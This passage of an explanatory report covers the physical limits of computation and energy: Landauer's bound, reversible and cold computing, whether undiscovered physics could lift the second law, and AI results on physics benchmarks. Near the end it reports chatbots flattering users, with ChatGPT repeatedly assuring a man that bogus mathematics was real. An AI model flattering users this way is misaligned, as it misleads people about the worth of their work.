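Here Q is the energy needed to switch a transistor, N is the number of transistors that switch (and of wires that charge) per operation, C is now the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the length of a wire, and V is the voltage.

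Q has to be well above Landauer's minimum because heat can flip a bit by accident. The chance of an accidental flip is about e^(−E/kT) for an energy barrier E. If a tenth of a chip's 80 billion transistors switch two billion times a second, the chip makes about 10²⁴ switches a day. Keeping errors below one a day requires a barrier of about 56 kT, or 80 times the minimum. A conventional chip turns that energy into heat at every switch. Ho and colleagues allow a range of 10 to 350 times the minimum.

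The estimate of N starts from a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. Only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at any moment, so N is 30 at best. Control circuits and other overheads could raise it to 3,000. Wire length ranges from 12.5 to 190 nanometres, and voltage from 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

If every quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors use about 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Together, that allows about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew random values from all the ranges and got a typical result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵, which is lower because the larger of the two terms dominates each draw. They then divided by 16 to compare this with 16-bit arithmetic, because the work of multiplying grows with the square of the length of the numbers. That figure is 207 times the efficiency of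 NVIDIA's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. In an online summary, Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

The chips of 2026 have closed some of this gap. At 16 bits, Rubin and the MI455X are about 130 and 100 times below the estimated ceiling, respectively. At 4 bits, a format the H100 did not support, the best chips are still 200 to 250 times below it.

The estimate deliberately leaves out several technologies, including light instead of wires for carrying data, memory that also performs arithmetic, carbon nanotubes and reversible logic. The CMOS ceiling for 8-bit operations is about 10¹⁵ per joule, some 30,000 times lower than the ceiling from Landauer's limit. Better engineering could in principle reduce that part of the gap, but only with machines very different from today's.

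### How long the gap would take to close

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware at roughly 40% a year. At that rate, a three-million-fold gap takes

ln(3,000,000) / ln(1.4) ≈ 44 years

to close, which means about 2070. The 200-fold or so left in CMOS would last about 16 years, into the early 2040s. Ten years would bring a 29-fold improvement, so the chips of 2036 would still be 100,000 times below the Landauer ceiling.

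Between 1946 and 2000, efficiency doubled every year and a half, faster than it has since. Even at that pace, chips would take 32 years to reach the ceiling. To reach it within a decade, they would have to become 4.4 times more efficient every year.

The recent rate may also overstate how fast the underlying technology is improving. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists a Meta chip that performed up to 2.1 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. The MI455X performs about 2.9 × 10¹², a 40% gain in two years instead of one, and Rubin only about 2.2 × 10¹². Part of the explanation is that designers have prioritized shorter numbers. Chu and colleagues note that NVIDIA doubled the width of Rubin's circuits for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but not for 16-bit numbers. Designers can't keep shortening numbers for much longer, because a number needs at least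 one bit.

However, the incentive to save energy has grown. In 2023, five years of electricity for an H100 cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price. But Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI is now short of power for its data centres, rather than money or floor space. AI has also begun to help design chips. OpenAI told them that AI assistance made Jalapeño's matrix circuits 10% smaller, and it says the team went from initial design to finished layout in nine months. Faster design could well raise the 40%, but a 10% reduction in circuit size is far smaller than a 4.4-fold gain every year.

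### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that erases less can do more with each joule. Ordinary logic gates routinely lose information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of the other three pairs of inputs.

A Toffoli gate avoids this by having three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original bits. Engineers can build a circuit for any calculation out of such gates.

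The intermediate results would soon fill the memory, but Bennett found a way to clear them without erasing. The machine calculates the answer, copies it into blank memory, and then runs the whole calculation backwards. For a calculation with a million steps and a 100-bit answer, this leaves 100 bits to erase eventually, instead of about ten million. The method takes roughly twice as many steps and a lot of extra memory.

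The hardware has to save energy as well. A conventional chip connects a wire straight to the power supply, which wastes half of CV² each time the wire charges. If the supply voltage rises gradually over a time t, the waste falls to about

CV² × (τ/t),

where τ is the time the wire naturally takes to charge. Taking 100 times as long as τ cuts the loss to a fiftieth. Engineers call this adiabatic charging. It makes each chip slower, so a company that wants the same amount of computing per second has to buy more chips. Since leakage continues however slowly a chip runs, there is also a speed below which slowing down no longer helps.

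Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, make the trade-off between energy use and speed precise for machines that learn. Like Maxwell's demon, such a machine can postpone the energy use that Landauer's limit requires for as long as it has blank memory. But releasing almost no heat takes almost unlimited time. They therefore recommend that anyone reporting bits per joule also report bits per second.

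Errors also set a minimum on energy use. When heat flips a bit at random, correcting it means erasing the record of which bit flipped, and erasing that unpredictable information takes energy. With one error per million steps, this information comes to about 2 × 10⁻⁵ bits per step. A reversible machine with that error rate could use as little as about 1/50,000 of the energy per step of a machine that erases one bit each step, and using even less would require fewer errors.

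Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) attributes the renewed interest in reversible computing to conventional CMOS logic fast approaching practical limits. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing tested Ice River, a silicon chip with a resonator that moves charge back and forth and recovers part of the energy its circuits would normally waste. The chip contained small test circuits, such as an adder, and its losses were far above Landauer's minimum. The test is good evidence that energy recovery works in ordinary silicon, but very little evidence about how a reversible AI chip would compare with Rubin.

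### Cold computers and quantum computers

Cooling a computer lowers Landauer's minimum, which is proportional to temperature, but refrigeration uses at least as much energy as this saves. At 4 kelvin the minimum is 75 times lower than at 300. If the heat is released into a room at 300 kelvin, Carnot's limit implies that removing one joule at 4 kelvin takes at least 74 joules of work. Including the original joule, the total is at least 75 joules, which cancels the 75-fold reduction. Real refrigerators at this temperature need several hundred joules or more for each joule removed.

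Cold machines can still be worthwhile because some materials lose all electrical resistance when cold. A superconducting chip can therefore avoid the losses that account for most of the energy an ordinary chip uses, but it has to save more energy than its refrigerator consumes.

A computer in space could radiate its heat without a refrigerator, but a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. A square metre radiates up to 460 watts at 300 kelvin and less than a twentieth of a watt at 30 kelvin. Running at 30 kelvin instead of 300 would make Landauer's minimum ten times lower, but the computer would need 10,000 times as much radiator area for each watt of heat.

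Quantum computers use reversible gates, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for the gates themselves. The operator still has to prepare the quantum bits in a known state, which is a form of erasure, and measure them at the end. Error correction repeats both steps throughout the calculation, measuring and then resetting a large share of the quantum bits in every round. At Landauer's minimum for room temperature, half a million resets every microsecond would use only about a billionth of a watt. The refrigerators and control electronics use far more than that. The large energy savings that quantum computers promise come from solving certain problems, such as factoring large numbers, in far fewer steps.

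### Is the brain already at its limit?

Some writers expect little from better hardware because they think evolution has already brought the brain close to its energy limit. Jacob Cannell argued this in a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, and critics there, including a user called DaemonicSigil, disputed it in 2023.

Lawrence estimates that the brain uses about 20 femtojoules per operation, millions of times Landauer's minimum. Cannell replies that the minimum for a single bit is the wrong comparison, because an operation at a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, is more like a multiplication than a flipped bit. He adds that each elementary step must be reliable enough to be useful, and that the result has to travel to other cells.

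The argument depends mainly on the energy needed to move a signal. Cannell treats a wire as a chain of short segments, each of which must use energy to pass the signal on, so the minimum energy grows with distance. Nerve fibres and the wires on a chip behave roughly like this. Charging one millimetre of ordinary chip wire to 0.7 volts and discharging it dissipates about 100 femtojoules, five times the total energy the brain uses for an operation, so the brain looks very efficient by comparison.

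The critics answer that moving a bit doesn't erase it, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy per millimetre. The same wire at 0.1 volts would waste 2 femtojoules. Light can travel kilometres through a glass fibre that needs no recharging along the way, although making and detecting the light takes energy. A reversible machine could also recover most of the energy it puts into its wires.

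Cannell's argument is therefore reasonable for irreversible machines that carry signals by charging wires, as brains and today's chips do. It fails as a claim about thermodynamics, because its figure for energy per millimetre comes from an assumption about the wire. The number of operations is also uncertain, because nobody knows how much of what happens at a synapse contributes to thinking.

This dispute matters less than one might expect. If a synaptic operation counts as one 8-bit operation, the brain performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, only about four or five times as many as the best chips of 2026, and the estimated limit for CMOS is more than 20 times the brain's figure. Even if the brain uses as little energy per operation as possible, its methods could still take more operations than a problem needs.

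### The ultimate bounds

Physics also limits the speed of computers that waste no energy. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs a time of at least h/(4E) to change into a clearly different state, where h is Planck's constant. It can therefore perform at most 4E/h operations a second, or 6 × 10³³ for one joule. The computer must contain this energy but doesn't use it up.

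In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all of its mass, 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc², took part in the calculation, it could perform 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Lloyd calculated that it could store about 10³¹ bits. A more general bound, which Jacob Bekenstein derived from the physics of black holes, limits the information in a sphere of radius R and energy E to

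2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this allows about 10⁴² bits.

None of these bounds will matter to a forecast for this century. Lloyd's computer would be a ball of radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees, with about as much energy as a 20-megaton hydrogen bomb, and nobody knows how to contain or program it. A Rubin chip, if it weighed a kilogram, would be about 34 orders of magnitude slower. If speed grew 40% a year, closing that gap would take more than 230 years. Heat would stop conventional machines long before then. A computer as fast as Lloyd's that erased ten bits per operation at room temperature would need the power output of 40,000 Suns.

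## Whether undiscovered physics could lift a limit

All the calculations so far assume the known laws of physics. If one of those laws is wrong, a bound derived from it may be wrong too. "New physics" usually means laws, particles or forces that current theories do not include. Some almost certainly remains undiscovered, but it may not affect an engine or a computer.

### Reasons to expect new physics

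Stars in the outer parts of galaxies move too fast for the gravity of the visible matter to hold them in orbit. The usual explanation is dark matter, an unidentified substance that makes up about five-sixths of all matter and isn't included in the standard theory of particles. Physicists also can't yet combine that theory with Einstein's theory of gravity under extreme conditions, such as those at the centre of a black hole.

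Physicists have been overconfident before. In *Do the Laws of Nature and Physics Agree About What is Allowed*, Rabinowitz points out that accepted laws often applied more narrowly than people realized and at times "missed the mark completely". He adds that scientists quickly forget such failures, which makes them less tolerant of new challenges.

The evidence for a new law can also lie in old data for decades. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity allowed. The modern figure is 43 seconds of arc per century, or about one extra full turn every three million years. Nobody explained the excess until Einstein did in 1915. A superintelligence that could reanalyse every data set in physics might find more such discrepancies.

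AI might also find patterns that people can't. In Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude*, the economist Noah Smith writes that human science looks for laws short enough to write down, but some useful patterns may be too complex for a person to notice. He expects AI to find and use them. His examples are materials science and biology, where such patterns would most likely follow from the known laws.

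### The air conditioner argument

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AI to cause a catastrophe, makes a similar point using an air conditioner. Somebody from the thirteenth century could study a correct design for one and still not understand why the air comes out cold. The machine relies on regularities that nobody knew then, such as the heat a liquid absorbs when it evaporates. A superintelligence's plan could likewise work for reasons we wouldn't see even after reading it.

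In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a similar example of an ancient blacksmith who learns to build a refrigerator. Quirk's review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes their guess that a superintelligence would use technology "that we didn't understand was allowed by the rules". Such technology would work within the rules. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, the book also discusses the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics.

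An air conditioner obeys the second law of thermodynamics. If the room is at 298 kelvin (25 °C) and the air outside is at 308 kelvin, the machine can move at most 298/10, or about 30, joules of heat per joule of work, which is the Carnot limit. A good household unit moves about four. Someone who knew thermodynamics but had never seen an air conditioner might not be able to explain how it works, but they could correctly predict that it needs power, that it releases more heat outdoors than it takes from the room, and that no improved model will move more than about 30 joules per joule of work at these temperatures.

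Nobody in the thirteenth century could have made those predictions, because nobody had discovered the laws behind them. The argument therefore supports expecting devices that baffle us, but it gives little reason to expect one that beats the Carnot limit. Yudkowsky himself applies it to human minds, which people understand much less well than heat.

In an older essay, *Universal Fire*, Yudkowsky explains why it is hard to change just one law. A match lights because of the chemistry of phosphorus, which follows from the laws for electrons and quarks. In a world where matches did not light, human bodies would fall apart too. A new force strong enough to help an engine would also have to be consistent with the chemistry we observe everywhere else.

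### Carroll's argument that everyday physics is complete

The physicist Sean Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that we already know all the physical laws underlying everyday life, including biology, chemistry and technology. These laws, known together as the Core Theory, are the Standard Model of particle physics plus Einstein's theory of gravity where gravity is weak. Carroll leaves out black holes, the early universe and dark matter, and he doesn't claim that physics is nearly finished or that knowing the particles explains psychology.

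His argument depends on a difference between the Core Theory and Newton's law of gravity. Newton's law doesn't indicate where it will fail, so only experiments could show whether it would fail under strong gravity, weak gravity or high speeds. The Core Theory, by contrast, is an effective field theory, which describes particles up to a chosen energy and treats everything above that energy as a source of small corrections. *Gravitons and Pions* (2019) explains that unknown high-energy physics can change the values of constants in such a theory, but not the quantum effects of low-mass particles at low energies.

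The relevant measure is energy per particle. The bond between two carbon atoms has an energy of 3.6 electronvolts, and nuclear reactions like those in the Sun involve up to about 10⁸ electronvolts. To be safe, Carroll sets the upper limit for everyday life at 10⁹ electronvolts. Accelerators have tested the theory up to about 10¹¹.

The theory could still be incomplete if the known particles behave slightly differently from what it predicts. Its equations allow infinitely many extra terms, but most are divided by a power of the energy at which new physics might begin. If that energy is 10¹¹ electronvolts, a term divided by its first power would change a 10-electronvolt chemical process by about one part in 10¹⁰, and a term divided by its square by about one part in 10²⁰. These estimates assume that the number multiplying each term isn't enormous, which is normal in theories that physicists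 can check but isn't guaranteed.

Unknown particles could also exist. Carroll uses a property called crossing symmetry to rule out most of them. If a particle X can push on an electron, the same interaction lets an electron and its antiparticle annihilate and produce X and anti-X. Colliders can therefore create any light enough particle that affects ordinary matter, and particles with stronger effects appear more often.

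CERN's previous large collider tested this by measuring how fast a heavy particle called the Z boson decays, since each extra type of light particle would speed up the decay. The result, expressed as a number of neutrino types, was 2.984, give or take 0.008, which fits the three known types. This rules out an unknown particle that is lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ electronvolts and interacts with matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of all those that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one hits an atom.

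Colliders could have missed heavier particles, but there can't be many of them nearby, because their total mass can't exceed that of the dark matter around us. If each particle has a mass of 10¹¹ electronvolts, this limit allows about three per litre, compared with about 2.5 × 10²² molecules in a litre of air.

Finally, a very light particle might interact too weakly to show up singly and yet build up into a force, as gravity does. Experimenters have looked for such forces between objects made of different materials, and Carroll summarizes the limits:

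| Range of the force | Strongest new force still allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre or more | Less than a thousandth of gravity |
| 0.1 millimetres | About as strong as gravity |
| 1 micrometre | 10⁹ times gravity, but 10⁻²⁷ of electromagnetism |
| Size of an atom | A millionth of electromagnetism |

The last limit is stricter than it looks, because a millionth of the energy of a carbon bond is about 1/7,000 of the thermal energy kT at room temperature. Random molecular motion would swamp an effect that small.

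### Objections to the argument

*Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) questions the assumption that small things determine how large things behave. People formed this assumption from objects such as cloth, which is made of threads, and then found that it also held for atoms. But field theory deals with distances far smaller than an atom, where everyday intuitions have failed before.

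This objection does not dispute the measurements, but it bears on whether something new could appear in a complicated system. Carroll concedes that a force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a human brain would produce it and a cantaloupe made of the same particles would not. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated this carefully. He also concedes that quantum measurements might not be completely random, and that the world might not be entirely physical.

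Those loopholes mostly interest people who doubt that physics can explain the mind. *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019), which examines an earlier version of the argument, largely agrees that experimenters should have found any field that carried psychic powers. The loopholes are even less likely to apply to engines and chips, which are much simpler than brains and whose energy use engineers measure constantly.

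A better objection is that a rare particle could matter to technology if it worked as a catalyst. Muons, short-lived heavy relatives of the electron, can do this. A muon can pull two hydrogen nuclei close enough to fuse, then do the same with other nuclei, about 150 times in the best experiments. These fusions release about 2.6 × 10⁹ electronvolts in total, but making the muon takes about 5 × 10⁹. A power station that used a similar particle that never decayed might be profitable.

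Some theories predict a more powerful catalyst, a heavy particle with a single magnetic pole. In some of them, this magnetic monopole would make protons decay, which could release about a thousand times as much energy from a kilogram of any material as fission gets from a kilogram of uranium. But nobody has confirmed a sighting of a monopole, and searches imply that fewer than one passes through each square metre in a thousand years. Even if somebody collected enough monopoles to run a power station, its energy would come from the mass of the protons, and it would still obey conservation of energy and the second law of thermodynamics.

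### Why the second law would probably survive

The second law depends less on which particles exist than on how many arrangements they can have. In both classical and quantum physics, two different states of an isolated system never evolve into the same state. Suppose a machine turned one joule of heat from a room at 300 kelvin into work and changed nothing else. The room's entropy would fall by 1/300 joule per kelvin. By S = k ln W, the number of possible arrangements of the room would shrink by a factor of about 10 to the power 10²⁰. To work reliably, the machine would have to turn each original arrangement into a different one of the remaining arrangements, which is impossible because there are far fewer of them.

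A new particle would add arrangements to the count, and a new force would change which arrangement leads to which, but neither would help the machine. For the argument to fail, new physics would have to merge different states into one and so destroy information about the past, which is a much more specific requirement than being undiscovered.

The second law of thermodynamics survived both of the twentieth century's revolutions in physics, quantum theory and relativity. Max Planck started quantum theory in 1900 by counting the ways to distribute small packets of energy, so quantum physics changed what physicists count to calculate entropy but kept the law. Relativity seemed to allow a violation, because throwing hot gas into a black hole would get rid of the gas's entropy. Then Bekenstein proposed that a black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area, so it rises when the gas falls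 in. Stephen Hawking's 1974 calculation that black holes give off heat supported him. *The unsung theory*, a Physics World review of a history of thermodynamics, describes the subject as supporting most of modern physics.

Current hints of new physics don't point to the second law either. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) considers the idea that heat flows only one way because some undiscovered law treats past and future differently. It sets out the objection that the known laws are effectively the same in both directions of time, and that puzzles such as dark matter seem unrelated to the one-way flow of heat.

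Physicists have had to qualify the law of conservation of energy. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that it follows if the laws of physics are the same at all times, but in an expanding universe space itself changes. Light travelling between galaxies loses about 7 parts in 10¹¹ of its energy each year, and general relativity provides no overall energy total in which the lost energy reappears. Galaxies themselves don't expand, so engineers can't use this effect to get around the law.

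### What earlier revisions did to energy and entropy

In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde reported that a gram of radium gives off about 100 calories an hour, enough to melt its own weight of ice, without visibly changing. Some physicists wondered whether conservation of energy had failed. William Crookes had already suggested that uranium takes energy from fast-moving air molecules, which would have made each atom a kind of Maxwell's demon. But when Julius Elster and Hans Geitel put uranium in a vacuum, it radiated as before.

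Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy found that radium atoms were turning into other elements and releasing energy stored inside them. Radium does run down, losing half its atoms in 1,600 years. Over its whole life, a gram gives off about as much heat as burning a quarter of a tonne of coal. Physicists had to give up the idea that atoms last for ever, but both laws of thermodynamics held.

Nuclear energy did overturn a derived bound. In 1862 Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun had probably been shining for less than 100 million years, because no known source of energy would have lasted longer. He made an exception for "sources now unknown to us". The Sun gets its energy from nuclear fusion and is 4.6 billion years old. Kelvin was right that the Sun needs a source of energy, but his list of sources was incomplete.

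Nuclear energy is the best precedent for expecting new physics to transform technology within a decade. Rutherford said in 1933 that anyone who expected useful power from atoms was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938, and a reactor was running in Chicago four years later.

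Splitting a uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts, compared with about four electronvolts from burning a carbon atom. A kilogram of uranium loses about a gram when its nuclei split, so mass alone isn't conserved, but the total of mass and energy is. A nuclear power station is still a heat engine, so the Carnot limit still applies to its efficiency.

Conservation of energy came closer to being overturned in the 1920s. Some nuclei decay by emitting an electron, and Charles Ellis and William Wooster measured the heat from one such element. They found about 0.35 million electronvolts per decay, a third of the energy each nucleus should have lost. Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy might be conserved only on average. Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carried off the rest, and Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected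 it in 1956.

Physicists used to assume that nature treats left and right alike, a rule called parity. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang reviewed the published experiments and found that none had tested the rule for the weak force, which causes beta decay. Chien-Shiung Wu's team then lined up cobalt nuclei in a magnetic field, at about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, and found that more electrons came out in one direction than in the other. Parity failed under conditions in which experimenters had not tested it, and no energy or entropy bound depended on it.

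Superconductivity refuted the expectation that every metal resists an electric current. In 1911, Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found that mercury's resistance vanishes at about 4 kelvin. A current in a superconducting ring can circulate for years without a battery, but drawing energy from it reduces the current. No law had required wires to waste energy, so eliminating that loss broke no physical limit. Superconductivity also involved no new particle or force. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained it in 1957 with ordinary quantum mechanics.

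Better machines are more likely to come from new materials like this than from new particles or forces. Carroll suggests that the pion, discovered in 1947, was arguably the last newly discovered fundamental particle or force to be used in technology. Engineers have since found cleverer ways to use the particles and forces they already had. Any new particles would probably either require an expensive accelerator and decay almost at once, or interact too weakly for anyone to control them.

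### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

On 23 September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light. The neutrinos had gone 730 kilometres through rock from CERN, near Geneva, to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner.

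The team had analysed about 16,000 neutrinos recorded over three years, and put the chance that a random fluctuation explained the result at far less than one in a million. It asked other physicists to look for mistakes. In November it repeated the measurement with shorter pulses, to rule out an error in the neutrinos' departure times, and got nearly the same answer.

There was already evidence against the result. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away reached Earth a few hours before its light. This was expected, because the light takes longer to escape from the star. If the neutrinos had been as fast as OPERA's seemed to be, they would have arrived about four years earlier. But the two groups of neutrinos had very different energies, so this evidence didn't quite rule out OPERA's result.

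In early 2012 the team found a badly connected optical fibre that delayed a timing signal by about 73 nanoseconds. It also found a clock running slightly fast, which had hidden part of the error. ICARUS, another experiment under the same mountain, timed seven neutrinos and found no difference from the speed of light. By June, OPERA's corrected result agreed.

### A superconductor that wasn't one

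In July 2023 a group in South Korea posted two papers claiming that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to about 127 °C. The evidence included a sharp drop in resistance near 105 °C and a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet. No law of physics forbids a superconductor at room temperature, so this claim was much more plausible than the claim that neutrinos travel faster than light.

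Laboratories around the world made their own samples within days. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed that the material contained copper sulfide, whose resistance falls more than a thousandfold at about the same temperature because its crystal structure changes. Researchers at Peking University found that ordinary magnetism could explain the partial floating. By mid-August a group at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart had grown pure crystals of LK-99 and found that they were insulators.

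### Signs of a mistaken announcement

- **Only one apparatus shows the effect.** OPERA's statistics were excellent, but they measured random error, and a loose cable shifts every result in the same direction.
- **Earlier measurements already disagree.** The neutrinos of 1987 were a warning that anyone could check in minutes.
- **Part of the expected evidence is missing.** LK-99 never floated freely as a good superconductor can. In 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, but the amount of fusion they reported should have produced enough neutrons to kill them.
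- **The effect shrinks as the measurements improve.** A sealed microwave chamber called the EmDrive seemed to produce thrust without pushing anything out, which would violate conservation of momentum. The thrust disappeared when a team in Dresden built a better mounting in 2021, because the original mounting had been expanding in the heat.

An announcement with none of these may still be wrong. But if a claim to beat the second law has even one, it makes sense to wait for a second laboratory to confirm the result.

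Chatbots are now another source of false breakthroughs. In August 2025 The New York Times reported on Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT about a supposed new mathematics. He asked dozens of times whether the ideas were real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He began to doubt them when Google's Gemini told him the chance that they were true was near zero. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. Smith still complains in the Noahpinion post that Claude is always telling him his ideas are brilliant.

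An AI's involvement doesn't make a claim false, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows. For a proposed law of nature, a useful first test is to present the theory as a stranger's to a different model, in a new conversation, and ask it to find the error. To be testable by measurement, the theory must also predict a number that differs from what the known laws predict.

### Whether thought alone could find a new law

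Yudkowsky wrote in *That Alien Message* that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. The story is about a civilisation that works out a great deal from very little data. The blogger titotal quotes the claim and sets out to test it.

At 30 frames a second, the apple has fallen about 2.2 centimetres by the third frame. Near the Earth, relativity's corrections to Newton's theory are about 7 parts in 10¹⁰. Over that distance, they amount to less than the width of an atom, which no webcam could detect. Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps behind Newton's theory. That may be true, but the machine would still need evidence that relativity is correct.

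*AGI Ruin* notes that each bit of information a reasoner couldn't already predict can rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty ideal bits, far fewer than scientists normally need, could therefore pick one theory out of a million. But if two theories predict the same result for an observation, repeating it won't help choose between them.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a more careful version in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book. They accept that fast minds must sometimes wait for results. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster cuts the trip only to 1 hour 12 minutes, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour. But they think good reasoners can also cut the waiting by getting more from old data, running many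 cheap tests at once, or building a device that works whichever theory is true.

Their main example is general relativity. Astronomers didn't photograph starlight bending around the Sun until 1919, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers could already tell the theory was correct because it explained Mercury's orbit. They are right that new data aren't always necessary. But Einstein needed no new experiment because astronomers had already observed Mercury for 150 years (Le Verrier used observations made between 1697 and 1848).

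*Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, a short explainer, makes a similar case and adds that simulations can often replace experiments if the result doesn't depend on unknown physics. This condition excludes the search for new laws, because a simulation contains only the laws programmed into it. Simulations can show what known physics implies, which is very useful for designing a solar cell or a chip.

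Existing data don't settle what dark matter is, for example. Proposed explanations range from particles with masses of 10⁻²² electronvolts to objects heavier than the Sun, a span of almost 90 orders of magnitude. A superintelligence might eliminate many of them by reasoning and suggest better ones. But many would still fit everything astronomers have seen, and choosing between them requires new observations. Smith likewise expects that where data are sparse, AI will struggle, as people do, to do more than make conjectures and suggest ways to collect more data.

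Lee and Yang's work on parity is probably the best model of what AI could contribute. They found by reading and thinking that no experiment had tested whether weak interactions conserve parity, and Wu's team needed only months to do so. An AI could look for other untested assumptions across all of physics, and some of the tests might be just as quick.

### How long the experiments take

Other tests need very large machines. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, saw its first collisions in 2009 and announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. The collider's proposed successor would need a 91-kilometre tunnel and about 15 billion Swiss francs, and would start operating in the 2040s. It would still fall far short of the energies at which quantum effects of gravity should become strong, about 10²⁸ electronvolts. Reaching those energies with the present collider's magnets would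 take a ring about 2,000 light years around.

AI could speed up the design and some of the construction. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget because researchers kept improving their methods. The Large Hadron Collider took 15 years from approval to first collisions. A similar saving would still leave 13 years, longer than the decade that "soon" means in this report.

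Smaller experiments are much faster. Physicists measure short-range forces with a torsion balance, a tabletop instrument in which a weight hangs from a thin fibre. An AI could suggest hundreds of improvements to such instruments, and one of them might reveal a new force within a few years. But earlier measurements have ruled out all but extremely weak forces at these energies. A force that a tabletop experiment could find soon would be a great discovery for physics, but probably far too weak to drive an engine.

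## What AI has achieved in physics so far

By December 2026, AI systems could do nearly any well-defined calculation that theoretical physicists gave them, often for a few dollars. They were much less reliable at whole research projects, and no AI had discovered a new law of nature.

### Fifty unpublished calculations

Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist, wanted to test AI on problems whose answers it couldn't have memorized. He began with one he had solved but never published, then asked specialists in other areas for the hardest problems they could supply. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) describes the resulting set of 50 problems, which range from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day.

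Many contributors took a calculation from a recent paper and changed it so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. For example, one problem about black holes adapts a paper's calculation from five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions. The solver has to find the paper, change the equations, write a program that handles infinities at the edges, and report a number. This took Raju about a day, even though he had co-written the paper. Two of the weaker AI systems used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

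The team tested agents, which are language models that can search the web and run programs. Each agent had one attempt at each problem and no hints. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of $2.33. Without web access it still solved 46, so it had probably memorized much of the research literature.

Astra's first score was lower, nearly 90%. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that the team showed Astra the experts' answers and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the experts' answers, and the experts checked and agreed. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of the wrong answers, now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it has comments on nearly all of them.

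In the problem that Astra missed, the solver is given a curve and must find an equation that would produce it. The other agents failed to solve it too. Physicists find new laws by working back from data to equations in this way, so the failure matters to anyone hoping that AI will find one. But it is weak evidence, because it comes from a single problem that is partly a trick question.

### Why no breakthrough followed

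Chandra and colleagues write that AI agents working on their own had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Their main explanation is that calculation comes late in research. A physicist first needs a theory, then a question worth asking about it, and then a way to turn that question into a calculation. By the time a problem has an answer that a program can check, somebody has already done much of the creative work.

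Chandra and colleagues also say that agents lack judgement about which problems to pursue. When a problem proves too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier one that is still interesting, and current agents do this badly. When asked to suggest new problems, agents tend to dwell on details that physicists find dull. Chandra and colleagues present these as impressions from their own experience and conversations, and they make no prediction about future systems.

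Timing may also be part of the explanation. OpenAI published its safety report on Astra in early September 2026, and *TheoPhysEval* appeared in October, which left little time to find and check a major result. The test couldn't have revealed a breakthrough either, because its organizers advised contributors to publish important results instead of submitting them as problems.

### Fifty-six whole projects

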